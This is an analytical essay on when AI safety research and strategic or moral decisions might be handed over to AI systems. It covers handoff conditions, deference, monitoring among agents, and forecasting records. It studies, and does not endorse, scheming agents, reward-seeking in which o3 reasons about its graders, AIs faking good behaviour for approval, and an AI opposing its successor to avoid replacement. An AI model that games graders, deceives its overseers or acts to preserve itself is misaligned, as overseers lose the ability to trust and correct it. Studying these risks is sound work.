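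The graders should avoid questions on which they already have strong opinions. For example, Clymer suggests asking how student loan policies will affect university enrolment instead of whether guns should be legal. Developers would train several agents under slightly different conditions, so that their biases differ. When the developers face a question such as whether to deploy a new model, the agents would do the equivalent of many months of research, debate the answer and give combined advice.

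Clymer wrote this in reply to an objection to an earlier post about when developers could "pass the buck" to AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, had asked how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI to give them good ones. In his example, a foundation has a groundless forecast of when advanced AI will arrive. It holds essay contests to find its mistakes, but its judges keep choosing essays that reassure it. An AI trained on those judges' decisions would learn to reassure the foundation too. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has raised a similar concern.

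Clymer's answer is that graders who don't know the right conclusion may still recognise a good way of reaching one. The foundation's judges could train an agent on other subjects, such as enrolment, and then let it apply the same habits to AI. They could also use questions that time will settle, where their opinions don't affect the score. Suppose an agent thinks an event has a 70% chance of happening, and its penalty is the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If it reports 70%, its average penalty is

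0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

If the agent reports 90% to sound more confident, its average penalty rises to 0.25. It gets the lowest average penalty by reporting its actual estimate, even if the people who set the question would prefer a different answer. As a related check, Clymer suggests keeping everything after 2020 out of the training data and testing whether the agents can forecast later events and rediscover important research.

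This is a good reply to the claim that graders can only pass on their own opinions, but a weaker one to the worry that the agents would learn to look reasonable. Clymer accepts that an agent whose real aim is approval would appear to seek the truth until the truth no longer won approval, and that developers would have to rule this out before relying on the method. Later findings on reward-seeking make it harder to assume that agents don't have this aim. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 from the run that Højmark and colleagues studied reasoned explicitly about their graders in about 30% of cases.

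Another disagreement is about agents that are neither loyal nor plotting. A commenter on Clymer's post argues that agents may have unsettled goals that shift with their surroundings, much as a lawyer might quit to become a monk, and that no amount of good behaviour in training would reveal this. Clymer expects a varied group of agents to notice and correct each other's lapses, and points out that institutions made up of people with mixed motives often improve over time. The commenter replies that people have long experience of how other people change, but almost none of how AIs do. Neither has much evidence, because nobody has yet let a group of highly capable agents do years' worth of research and then checked whether their goals had changed.

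### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, would rather build AI that has no goals. In 2025 he and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions about it without trying to change it. People could use it to help with research. They could also use it to estimate the risk that another AI's planned action would cause harm, and block the action if the risk was too high.

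The system would have two parts. One would generate theories that might explain the data and work out how probable each is. The other would answer questions using all the theories, weighted by their probability. Suppose someone asks how likely a new model is to cause serious harm. A theory with a 60% probability implies a 1% risk, and a theory with a 40% probability implies a 20% risk. The answer would be 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 20%, or 8.6%, while an AI that relied only on the likelier theory would report 1%.

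Scientist AI would also treat what people write as something to explain. If a company announces that its model is safe, the system should consider why the company might have written that instead of just learning to repeat it. This is meant to separate what is true from what people say or like to hear, since ordinary training on human text and approval tends to mix them up.

Bengio founded a non-profit called LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea, which was still a research project at the start of 2026. Even if it works, someone could turn such a system into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve some goal and then carrying out the answer. The system would also have to discover the right theories, because averaging theories doesn't remove a mistake they all share.

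## What must hold before safety research is handed over to AI?

Better training and oversight may give people more reason to trust an AI researcher, but someone must eventually decide when to stop checking its work. Josh Clymer addressed that decision in the post that prompted Yudkowsky's objection about the foundation and its essay contests. Clymer considers a developer to have "passed the buck" once AI agents do most of its AI research and human oversight makes little difference to safety. Others call roughly the same thing handoff.

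A company could hand safety research over to AI without announcing it. In Clymer's example, agents complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks every day, and a person still has to press a button to approve the results. Reviewing each task for five minutes would take more than 100 people working eight-hour days, and five minutes is hardly enough to judge half a day's work.

### Clymer's two conditions

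Clymer doesn't ask whether passing the buck is safe in absolute terms, only whether it is safer than continued human oversight. It is safer if two conditions hold:

- **Capability:** the agents are better than the people they replace at everything the task requires, including anticipating dangers and noticing where they might be wrong.
- **Trust:** the agents are about as safe as they appear to be, and will stay at least as safe as those people until the task is finished.

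Clymer compares the AIs with real people, who leak secrets, make mistakes and could even collude with a misaligned AI. Removing people could therefore reduce the risk. But people have far more experience with each other than with AIs, so Clymer accepts that the AIs should face much stricter checks.

A developer could test capability much as it would test a job applicant. Experts would question the agents and work alongside them for months. They would also give the agents a long project with a known outcome, such as rediscovering safety research from 2024 that the developer had kept out of the training data. Clymer expects capability to be the easier condition to check. Epoch AI's tests suggest that current models don't yet meet that condition for whole assignments.

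Trust is harder to establish, and Clymer offers four arguments that a developer could combine. The agents might be aligned and able to keep each other aligned. They might watch one another so closely that none could misbehave without another reporting it. AIs working under human supervision might already have studied the decision so thoroughly that more human research would hardly change the answer. Or the agents might have an incentive to behave well, such as a promised share of the company's profits.

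Clymer would much rather rely on alignment than on having the agents monitor each other, which would eventually fail as they became more capable. Monitoring also works only if the agents have different faults. Copies of one model often share faults, so if one copy accepts a bad idea, the others might too.

### Three ways to pass the buck

The developer also has to choose what to hand over.

| Form | What the AI has to do | Clymer's comparison |
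|---|---|---|
| Direct | Do all the remaining work of creating safe superintelligence | Hiring someone to manage the whole project |
| Iterated | Build a more capable AI that people can trust, which then does the same | Hiring a recruiter to find the manager |
| Advisory | Work out whether people should trust it with either of these tasks | Asking a credible friend whether they would suit the job |

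A dishonest AI could recommend itself when asked whether people should trust it, so the developer would need separate evidence that the AI is honest. Even an honest AI might overlook something important, so Clymer would combine the three forms and have people learn what the larger tasks involve before they accept the AI's advice.

The iterated form relies on small steps. An AI that can be trusted with three months of work might build and check one that can be trusted with six, and so on until the AIs can do decades of work. Yudkowsky compared this to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, until the first group is supposedly in charge of a government. Clymer replied that each AI would create the next one rather than control it. That makes the sequence easier to build, but every step then depends on trust, because the earlier AIs couldn't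 stop a later one that turned against them.

Another commenter doubted that several AIs with three months each could do what one could do in six, because some work has to happen in sequence and much is lost when one worker continues from another's notes. Clymer conceded that the example was probably a poor way to build a successor, but had meant it only to show how trust could pass from one AI to the next.

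A third commenter imagined a kind, well-behaved musician who is put in charge of the economy and ruins it. The musician's kindness was real, but it didn't supply the judgement needed for the new job. Clymer answered that this is covered by the capability condition, which requires the agents to match top human experts. Another commenter thought that, besides not faking its good behaviour, an AI must also try hard to do what people want on long, confusing tasks that are hard to check.

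### Good work that nobody can check

This last requirement is central to the account of deference to AI that Ryan Greenblatt wrote with Julian Stastny for Redwood Research. In their account, the AIs must not be scheming and must also be competent and well motivated on work that nobody can check. Greenblatt mostly treats scheming as a separate problem and asks what else could go wrong.

Ordinary commercial pressure may not produce AIs that can be trusted with safety research. When a model writes bad code, customers complain and the company fixes the problem, but nobody may notice in time if a model chooses a poor direction for ten years of alignment research. Greenblatt therefore thinks AIs could become very good at AI development while remaining poor at the judgement that handoff requires.

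The AIs should roughly match the best human experts, both in safety research and in making sound decisions with little feedback. The outcome should be about as acceptable as if a varied group of conscientious safety researchers had done the work. The AIs should also accept correction and shutdown, and people should keep control of long-run decisions about values. Forethought, a research organisation, has published an essay that argues for handing moral decisions to AIs as well.

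The AIs would have to remain trustworthy through an enormous amount of work. Greenblatt imagines thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies running at perhaps 50 times human speed for months, giving each a decade or two of experience. In that time they might drift from their original aims or convince each other of something false. Even so, Greenblatt guesses that most of the difficulty lies in getting AIs to match top experts safely for a month, and that extending this to a decade would be easier.

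Greenblatt thinks AIs with the judgement of almost any thoughtful person in AI safety would be good enough, even though experts in the field disagree so much. Bad choices might make the work five times slower but wouldn't usually ruin it, and developers could combine AIs that reason in different ways.

A commenter on Redwood Research's essay objected that experts rarely act on a mixture of their colleagues' views, so they all seem biased towards their own views. Combining AIs modelled on these experts would not remove that bias. Greenblatt replied that the estimate already allowed for shared biases, but agreed that companies might insist on AIs that think the way the company does.

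*AI 2040*, a plan for the transition to superintelligence, also relies on AIs that can reason well about philosophical questions. One of its writers has since acknowledged that such AIs may be very difficult to build and may not arise by default, and wished the team had thought about this more carefully.

### The basin of good deference

The first AIs to take over safety research wouldn't have to be perfect if they could improve their successors. Greenblatt calls this hoped-for situation a "basin of good deference". An AI is in the basin if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to make sure the AIs it builds are more so. Clymer compares this to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the middle after a small push but falls out after a hard one.

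A simple calculation shows the difference this makes. Suppose the first AI falls 10 points short of being fully trustworthy on an imaginary scale. Each generation repairs half of the shortfall it inherits, but making the next AI more capable adds 1 new point. The shortfall drops to 6, then to 4, and eventually settles at about 2. If each generation instead makes the inherited shortfall 20% worse and adds the same new point, the shortfall reaches about 88 after ten generations.

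Both chains start with the same AI and differ only in their ability to repair faults. In practice the starting point matters too, because an AI with serious faults is probably worse at finding faults. An AI also can't deliberately repair a fault it doesn't recognise. If it shares a blind spot with the people who trained it, it may pass it on while everything it can measure improves.

Nobody knows whether such a basin exists or how hard it is to reach. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like it exists and worries more that developers will fail to get their AIs into it.

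Staying in the basin takes extra work, which Greenblatt measures as a "tax". The tax is the research effort spent on keeping the AIs trustworthy, divided by the effort spent on making them more capable. If the same computers and researchers have to do both,

extra time needed = tax × time needed for the capability gains

Suppose a company needs two months of research to reach some level of capability. A tax of 50% adds one month, and a tax of 1,000% adds 20 months. If a rival is three months behind, moves at the same speed and has no tax, the company stays ahead only if its tax is below 150%.

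Greenblatt thinks the tax could be anywhere from negligible to well over 100%. It should eventually fall, because plentiful AI labour probably helps safety work more than capability work. The AIs could also gain time, for instance by helping negotiate an agreement or giving rivals better alignment methods. If the first AIs are well prepared, Greenblatt puts their chance of managing the risks at perhaps more than 90%, even with a lead time of only about a month. That estimate is a guess, and it assumes the company has already done the hardest part.

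### Tests before handoff

Greenblatt's proposed tests are useful only if developers have already ruled out scheming by other means. Greenblatt suggests four kinds:

- research in a field where experts can judge the result, with the known answers removed from the training data
- trial projects in alignment itself, starting with less dangerous ones
- interviews and exams on narrow problems, including difficult conceptual ones
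- situations in which the AI could easily get something it might want, such as a high score, by behaving badly

Unpublished research would be especially useful for the first kind. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, which study risks from advanced AI, both have some unpublished results that may resemble the hardest work an AI would take over. An AI that had never seen these results could try to reproduce or improve on them.

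Developers would also need evidence that an AI keeps behaving well when humans no longer check its work. They could train several versions of the AI, giving some of them poor supervision and only short tasks, then have much better reviewers test them all on longer tasks. If the poorly supervised versions do almost as well as the others, the quality of supervision may not matter much. If they do much worse, the AI that developers plan to rely on probably falls short too, since its own supervision was imperfect.

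The tests could be surprisingly long. Greenblatt suggests a trial lasting a fifth as long as the AIs would work after handoff, so three months of work would require a trial of about 18 days. At 50 times human speed, the AIs would do around two and a half years of human work in that time.

Experts might then need years to judge the result. The trial also couldn't include the most dangerous tasks, such as building a smarter AI. Greenblatt expects the testing to be a mess if a company has only a few months for it, and much easier with a few years. A commenter on Redwood Research's essay asked why people couldn't do much of it in advance, for example by writing high-quality test questions now. They could probably prepare the exams and the withheld research early, but not the trials, which require the AI itself.

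How good the test results must be before a handover depends on the alternatives. Greenblatt would weigh the benefit of more preparation against the benefit of giving the AIs more time to work before a rival or some other danger forces action. With very little time left, it could make sense to hand research over even to AIs that are probably scheming. This reasoning is consistent as decision theory, but a company in a hurry could use it as an excuse to accept almost any test result, so someone outside the company should judge how much time is left.

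### Why hand over to the weakest AIs that can do the work?

Greenblatt recommends handing safety research over to AIs only slightly above the minimum ability needed, rather than waiting for the most capable AI available. Weaker AIs are less likely to be scheming, and people can oversee their training more easily. They also do less damage if someone steals or misuses them. AIs at this level would be about as capable as top human experts but much faster, and they could decide for themselves whether to build something smarter.

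A more capable AI would also work faster, but this may save little time overall. Suppose people need four months to prepare the handoff, and the AIs then have to do a year's worth of human research before they can trust a more capable successor. AIs that work 20 times as fast as people would take about 18 days, and AIs that work 500 times as fast would take less than a day. The faster AIs would save only about two and a half weeks out of more than four months.

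The minimum capability needed for handoff might still be dangerously high. If handoff requires AIs that learn from as few examples as the best human experts, those AIs could become far superhuman by training on much more data than a person sees in a lifetime. Greenblatt guesses that handoff doesn't require such efficient learning, but isn't confident. Developers could lower the minimum by training AIs to be especially good at the conceptual work that safety depends on, instead of making them better at everything.

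Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen turned this reasoning into a plan in the alignment roadmap that accompanies *AI 2040*. It is written for a responsible company that leads its rivals by between one and twelve months, which is far less time than the main plan in *AI 2040* would provide. The company would go through four phases:

1. It prepares while its AIs are still too weak to pose a major direct threat.
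2. Once AIs have at least tripled the pace of research labour, it uses them for safety work under close control.
3. When the AIs are capable enough for handoff, it stops making them more capable and spends most of its lead time making them trustworthy.
4. It hands over and leaves the AIs the rest of the lead time.

The company pauses in the third phase because that is when its AIs can contribute most to safety research without being more dangerous than necessary. The roadmap allows exceptions for a company with a large lead, which could pause earlier and pause again later. A company that has found a reliable way to prevent scheming might also continue past the minimum if its other preparations weren't finished.

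Greenblatt and Larsen call the roadmap a very rough draft. They think its most likely outcome may be a takeover by misaligned AI, because a company in this position has so little time. They recommend the roadmap as the best use of limited resources, but expect companies to do something less sensible.

In particular, they expect companies to keep making AIs more capable for too long and to delay a deliberate handoff, because training a stronger model sounds less frightening than putting a weaker one in charge. Companies would then lose control gradually as their staff fell behind, and might also miss the right moment to pause. Sam Bowman's 2024 essay *The Checklist* described a stage in which AI greatly speeds up research but people can still follow what it does, and warned that this stage could end abruptly if AI-assisted research suddenly led to much faster progress.

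### Can decades of research fit into three months?

One reader's reconstruction of the case for early handoff puts numbers on it. Suppose a rival is three months away from setting off very rapid AI progress, and the research needed to manage the danger would take people 25 to 125 years. Three months is a quarter of a year, so the AIs would have to work

25 ÷ 0.25 = 100 times as fast, or 125 ÷ 0.25 = 500 times as fast

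The same reader suggests that AIs might think 50 times faster than people. Replacing 1,000 human researchers with 100,000 AIs might add a factor of 10 to 20, and working around the clock might add a factor of 3. Together, these would make research 1,500 to 3,000 times faster, well above what is needed.

The estimate already includes some diminishing returns, because a workforce 100 times as large speeds up the work only 10 to 20 times. Even if the extra workers added nothing, faster thinking and longer hours would give a 150-fold speed-up, which would be enough for 25 years of research but not for 125.

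However, AIs can't speed up everything. Some experiments require a training run that takes weeks however quickly the researcher thinks, and the company has only so many chips. If a share *f* of the original research time can't be shortened, and the AIs do the rest *s* times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (*f* + (1 − *f*) ÷ *s*)

Engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Here are the results if *s* is 1,500.

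| Share of the research time that can't be shortened | Overall speed-up | Research done in three months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,500 | 375 years |
| 0.1% | 600 | 150 years |
| 1% | 94 | 23 years |
| 5% | 20 | 5 years |
| 10% | 10 | 2.5 years |

If AIs have three months to do 25 years of research, and 1% of the work has to run at its normal speed, that 1% alone takes the full three months. For 125 years of research, 0.2% of the work would take as long. In either case, the AIs would have to do everything else instantly.

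The AIs might avoid some of these delays by running experiments in parallel or designing smaller ones. Greenblatt also expects safety research to depend less on computing power than capability research does. But experiments can't run in parallel when each depends on the last. A 100-fold speed-up therefore requires the AIs to avoid almost every slow step, and nobody has shown that they can.

This calculation is also the best argument against keeping people in charge of checking. If reviewing the research takes people a tenth as long as doing it, the overall speed-up can't exceed tenfold, however fast the AIs are. The reader's reconstruction puts the speed-up from methods such as debate at about tenfold. The roadmap's estimate is lower for the period in which people still supervise closely. Safety research would go only about three times as fast on average, even as AIs speed up the labour of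 AI research by between 3 and 15 times, so three months would produce about nine months of safety research.

If 25 years of research must be done in three months, people can't check it all, so they must either trust the AIs or leave most of it undone. But the figure of 25 to 125 years is an assumption, as the reader who proposed it admits. If the real figure were two and a half years, a tenfold speed-up would be enough, and people could keep checking. The case for early handoff depends more on this number than on anything about the AIs, and no one has a good way to estimate it.

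The figures also don't fit well with the advice to use the weakest AIs. At 20 times human speed, 25 years of research would take 15 months. To finish sooner, the first AIs would have to work in large numbers or quickly build faster successors, and building successors would lose some of the safety gained by starting with weak AIs.

### What could break the argument?

The plan first needs a responsible developer. Greenblatt describes a company leader who would rather have a 90% chance of personally building superintelligence, with a 30% chance of AI takeover, than a 20% chance of building it with no risk of takeover. If the AIs advised this leader to slow down, the leader would ignore them, and much of the benefit of handoff would be lost. An honest AI might also say that the company had been reckless, which gives the company a reason to train its AIs to be less honest or less perceptive.

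Even a responsible company could hand over safety research too soon. Waiting has some value even if the company learns nothing in the meantime, because governments might intervene, the rival might run into difficulties or the companies might reach an agreement. A failed handoff would remove the chance of such a rescue. If that chance were even 2% each month, it would be nearly 10% over five months. The case for early handoff leaves this out by treating a catastrophe after one month as no worse than one after six.

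The people in charge could also misuse the AIs. The skills that make an AI good at managing a crisis, such as strategy and forecasting, would also help a chief executive or a government seize power. Human oversight offers little protection, because the people misusing the AI may be the ones who control the safeguards. Handing over to a weaker AI limits the damage somewhat, but less so if that AI is trained to be especially good at strategy.

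The preference for weak AIs assumes that larger models are more likely to scheme, but they might be safer. If bad behaviour mostly comes from poorly graded training tasks, a larger model that learns from fewer examples could train on a small set that people had graded carefully. There isn't much evidence either way. Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking grew as o3 received more reinforcement learning, but they studied the amount of training rather than model size, and reward-seeking isn't the same as scheming.

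Finally, there may be no basin of good deference. People could still defer to AIs on other tasks, but they couldn't rely on each generation to make the next more trustworthy. If a basin exists but is small, the first handoff would have to be nearly right. A company might not be able to tell beforehand which case it is in, since the early generations could look good in all of them.

### Alternatives to handoff

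The least drastic alternative is to hand over the research but leave the strategic decisions to people. A commenter on Redwood Research's essay, who builds alignment tests with Claude's help, hopes that people can do much of the high-level planning beforehand and then defer to the AIs mainly on how to carry it out. Waiting for people to make a few decisions a week would slow the AIs down, but not necessarily by much. However, people would probably struggle to make those decisions well if they couldn't follow the research behind them.

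A company could also stop improving its AIs and let its rivals overtake it. It would put all its resources into safety and give the results to whoever ended up ahead. Greenblatt and Larsen think this may look like the obviously moral choice in hindsight, and that it would send governments a believable warning because the company would be giving up its lead. But they doubt any chief executive would agree to it, and the new leader might not use the safety methods it received.

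A more speculative option is to run detailed copies of human brains on computers. These emulated people could work at the speed of AIs, so nobody would have to trust an AI's judgement on hard-to-check questions. The roadmap estimates, with very low confidence, that this would take three to five years once powerful AIs existed and cost perhaps trillions of dollars. Three to five years is far too long for a company with a lead of a few months. Increasing the intelligence of living adults would be even more speculative.

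More time makes all of these options easier. In one scenario, governments would first learn to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work, then halt frontier development until researchers had good reason to think they could continue safely. The policy plan described in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* would instead slow progress through a verified agreement between the United States and China. According to *AI 2040*, this would give many people years with access to roughly human-level AIs to work on the philosophical problems that a rushed company would have to leave to its AIs.

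Greenblatt agrees that gaining more time would be much better than rushing the handoff, and defends rushing only for a company that has failed to gain that time. AIs could help gain time while people still supervise them, for example by designing equipment that lets each country check whether the other is keeping to an agreement. People could test that equipment before relying on it.

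## Can AI be trusted with strategic and moral questions?

Suppose a government asks an AI whether to sign a treaty with a rival that limits the most advanced AI development. Engineers can test the equipment that would monitor the treaty, but they can't test whether signing it is wise. Like the decision whether to train the next model, this choice arises only once, its results may take years to appear, and nobody will see what would have happened otherwise.

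The answer also depends on values. Suppose everyone agrees that the treaty would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 8% but raise the chance that the rival ends up ahead from 30% to 40%, because the rival might cheat. Signing then makes sense only if a catastrophe would be more than five times as bad as the rival getting ahead. Whether it would be is a value judgment that can't be settled by forecasting, and an AI that only recommends signing has made that judgment for the government. The government could instead ask the AI for the four probabilities and weigh them itself, but it would still need to know whether they were reliable.

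A single outcome is weak evidence of an adviser's judgement. Suppose an adviser is equally likely to be good, and right 80% of the time, or mediocre, and right 60% of the time. One correct answer raises the chance that the adviser is good from 50% to 57%. After 79 correct answers out of 99, the odds that the adviser is good would be about 7,000 to 1. The best evidence about AI judgement therefore comes from contests with many questions.

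### The forecasting record

In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). The website Metaculus runs the Cup, a seasonal contest in forecasting world events, mainly for people. Bots can enter but can't win prizes. AFP reported that AI systems took the top two places. The contest was fairly close on 20 August, when the leading bot had 661 points and the best human had 621 (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

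The winner of a large contest is usually lucky as well as skilled. Metaculus also runs a comparison that depends less on luck, between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. Metaculus chooses the bots by their scores on other questions, so a bot can't make the team through luck on the questions used in the comparison. In the spring 2026 round, the teams forecast the same 99 questions, and the bots could not see the professionals' answers. Typical questions in that tournament were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to list its shares before 15 March.

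The score for each question depends on the probability that each team gave to what actually happened:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

A negative score means the professionals did better. Suppose the professionals give an event an 80% chance and the bots give it 60%. If it happens, the bots score −29. If it doesn't, the bots had given the actual outcome 40% and the professionals only 20%, so the bots score +69. Even if 80% is exactly right, the bots will win a fifth of such questions and lose by an average of only about 9 points per question overall. A small lead over 99 questions can therefore easily be due to luck.

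| Round | Bots' average score | Statistically significant lead for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In spring 2025, if the professionals gave an outcome a 70% chance, the bots would typically have given it about 57%. In the latest round, from May to August 2026, the bots would have given it 69.8%. Wilson (2026) calculates in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that two equally good teams would show a gap at least as large as the latest one about 94% of the time.

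Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, so people still had a slight edge as individuals. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the team of the best ten bots.

A second test, ForecastBench, gives a similar result. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, explains that a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50 on this test, and one with perfect foresight scores 100. By October the best AI forecasters scored 68.8, the typical superforecaster 68.9 and ordinary people 62.8, so even superforecasters were closer to the score for always answering 50% than to a perfect score.

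Good Judgment, a company that supplies superforecasters' predictions to clients, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores date from 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. The Metaculus comparison largely answers this objection, because its professionals forecast recent questions and could discuss them, and the result was still a tie.

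Good Judgment's other objection is that many test questions have answers in existing databases, while clients ask about new situations with little data. This objection is harder to answer. AIs may also rely on other people's forecasts. When the Financial Times tested an AI system on US interest rate decisions, the system predicted them as well as the market did, but its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. A government deciding whether to sign an unprecedented treaty would have no such prices to consult.

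### From forecasts to advice

That government needs to know what will happen if it signs and what will happen if it doesn't. AIs may be worse at conditional forecasts like these. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there expect gradual improvement, but in November they still thought the best human forecasters were ahead on these questions.

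Even a correct conditional forecast can be misleading. Countries that sign treaties may already trust each other more than countries that don't. An AI could therefore be right that conflict is less likely after a signing, even if signing does nothing to prevent conflict. To find out whether AIs can distinguish correlation from causation, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see how the result changes, which they can't do with real decisions. However, success in a game might not carry over to diplomacy.

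Forecasters also have a poor record on AI itself, which matters for a treaty about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. As Alexander recounts, in summer 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a list of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year. In November, a proof made with AI settled one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. This miss alone proves little, since events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, but most of the errors Todd found were also underestimates.

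A forecast can also change what it predicts. If two governments have signed a treaty and each one's adviser says the other side will probably cheat, each government has a reason to cheat first, and both forecasts come true. Nobody could tell from the outcome that different advice might have saved the treaty.

The forecasting record is good evidence that AI can help with the short-term, checkable parts of a strategic question, such as whether the rival's parliament will approve the treaty by June. It is much weaker evidence that AI can be trusted with the recommendation as a whole.

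### When should people defer to a better judge?

Suppose an AI became better than any person at judging whether a rival would keep its promises. A minister who disagreed with it would have to decide how much weight to give their own opinion. Philosophers were debating this question about human experts long before AI advisers existed.

Preemptionists think that an authority's verdict should replace a person's own reasons. Joseph Raz developed this idea for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski extended it to belief. On the rival total evidence view, the verdict is one piece of evidence to weigh with everything else, though it may be by far the strongest.

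The two views can lead to different advice. Suppose the AI is right about such promises 80% of the time and the minister 70% of the time. The AI predicts that the rival will keep the treaty, but the minister, who has negotiated with the rival for years, thinks it will cheat. The minister will sign only if the rival is at least 75% likely to comply.

A preemptionist minister adopts the AI's 80% and signs. A minister who follows the total evidence view combines both opinions. If compliance and cheating were equally likely to begin with, and the two judges make their mistakes independently, the chance of compliance is

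0.8 × 0.3 ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

This minister doesn't sign yet. The same calculation gives a higher figure than the AI's record when the two agree.

| | How often this happens | Chance that the AI is right, on the total evidence view | Chance that the AI is right, for a preemptionist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister agrees with the AI | 62% | 90% | 80% |
| Minister disagrees | 38% | 63% | 80% |

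The preemptionist is right about the average but ignores information about which cases are risky. Still, the AI is more likely to be right than the minister when they disagree, and a minister who overruled it every time would be right only 70% of the time. This is the best argument for preemption, because people tend to give their own opinions too much weight, and a simple rule of deferring might protect them from that mistake.

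The calculation also depends on the minister having evidence that the AI lacks. If the AI has already read the minister's notes and allowed for them, counting them again would be a mistake, and 80% might be right. The total evidence view is therefore demanding, because people have to work out how much of their own evidence the AI has already used.

Preemption, or setting aside one's own reasons and deferring to an authority's verdict, is riskier with an AI than with a human expert, partly because people often can't see how the AI reached its verdict. An AI may also make an absurd mistake in the same confident tone as a correct answer, and people who have set their own reasons aside have no way to recognise it. The more often people defer, the less they practise judging for themselves, and the harder it becomes to notice when the AI's track record no longer applies.

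Harford similarly argues that experts and decision-makers learn from working through a scenario together, and that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. A government that only asks an AI for a forecast loses these benefits even if the forecast is right.

For a decision like the treaty, the total evidence view is the better guide. It lets people give the AI's judgment a lot of weight on questions where it has a long record, and less on questions unlike any it has faced. It also gives people a reason to keep their own expertise, which preemption does not.

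### Could AI advisers warn against a race?

Some people hope that AI advisers will help society avoid losing control of AI development. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* imagines AIs that analyse policy for decision-makers throughout society. If recursive self-improvement were about to get out of control, an honest adviser with good judgement should notice and say so, and people could coordinate around its advice. The essay builds on a suggestion by Wei Dai, who writes about AI strategy, that AIs might realise they aren't good enough at alignment or philosophy to build successors safely, and might then help people arrange a pause.

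It isn't obvious that anyone would listen to an AI's warning. People have given similar warnings for years without stopping the AI race, and Alexander observes that politicians are hard to persuade with forecasts. People might take the warning more seriously if the AI had a long public record of being right. It would also be more credible from a model whose developer profits from racing, since that developer had a strong incentive to train the model to say something else.

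But that reason to interfere is also the plan's main weakness, because developers could train such concerns out of a model without outsiders knowing. An AI that tells users what they want to hear might also fail to warn them. The essay compares a good adviser to a doctor, who serves the patient's health rather than the patient's wishes and also has duties to the public.

An AI might also warn against building its successor because it wants to avoid being replaced. David Mannheim has pointed out that an AI that helps build a better model is arranging its own replacement. An AI with this motive would give the same advice as one that saw a real danger, so people would need evidence about the danger that didn't depend on the AI's word. For example, the AI could predict that the next model will fail a particular safety test, and people could run the test.

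Even a good warning might fail if only some people believed it. Suppose two companies are racing, and each believes that its results would be worth the following:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

If each company expects the other to slow down, each does best by slowing down too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Now suppose just one company's adviser is overconfident and plays down the danger, so racing alone looks to that company to be worth 5 instead of 3. That company will race whatever its rival does. The rival still believes the warning, but racing is now worth 2 to it and slowing down alone is worth 0, so both companies race.

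The essay therefore recommends testing whether AIs reason honestly and carefully, and setting up institutions that help people compare conflicting advice. A commenter doubts that developers can give AIs good judgement without making them more capable in general. AIs are still weaker at philosophy and long-term strategy, where they have little data or feedback to learn from. If developers fix this by making AIs learn more from less data, they could speed up the race that AI advisers are supposed to prevent.

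### Who should make moral decisions?

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, rather than only advise on them. The essay sets six conditions. The AIs must be aligned, good at philosophy and intelligent enough for the decisions they are given. Their preferences must be stable, changing only for good reasons, but they must not lock in their current values. They must also have proved themselves on less important decisions, such as running a company.

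The main argument for trusting AI with moral questions is that people have a terrible moral record. Nearly every past society accepted some practice that now seems appalling, and it would be surprising if ours were an exception. The stakes could also grow enormously. If digital minds can be conscious, most future beings may be digital, and people might ignore their suffering as they mostly ignore the suffering of wild animals. Carefully trained AIs could be more compassionate than people and think through moral questions faster.

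Bentham's Bulldog thinks this requires AIs that can go beyond current human values. Philosophers disagree, for instance, about whether a huge population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller, happier one. If such questions have right answers, the AIs should look for them. If not, the AIs could work out a compromise that gives each moral theory as much influence as it would have among people who had reflected carefully.

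However, people would have to recognise moral skill in an AI before they could hand moral decisions over to it. The essay suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans, but philosophers disagree with each other about the arguments they would have to judge. An AI that rejects a common moral belief may have found a mistake in it or may be misaligned, and its arguments could sound equally good either way. The essay would also require leading AIs from several companies to agree on a plan. This would make it harder for one company to seize power, but it would protect less well against moral mistakes, because AIs from different companies can share errors.

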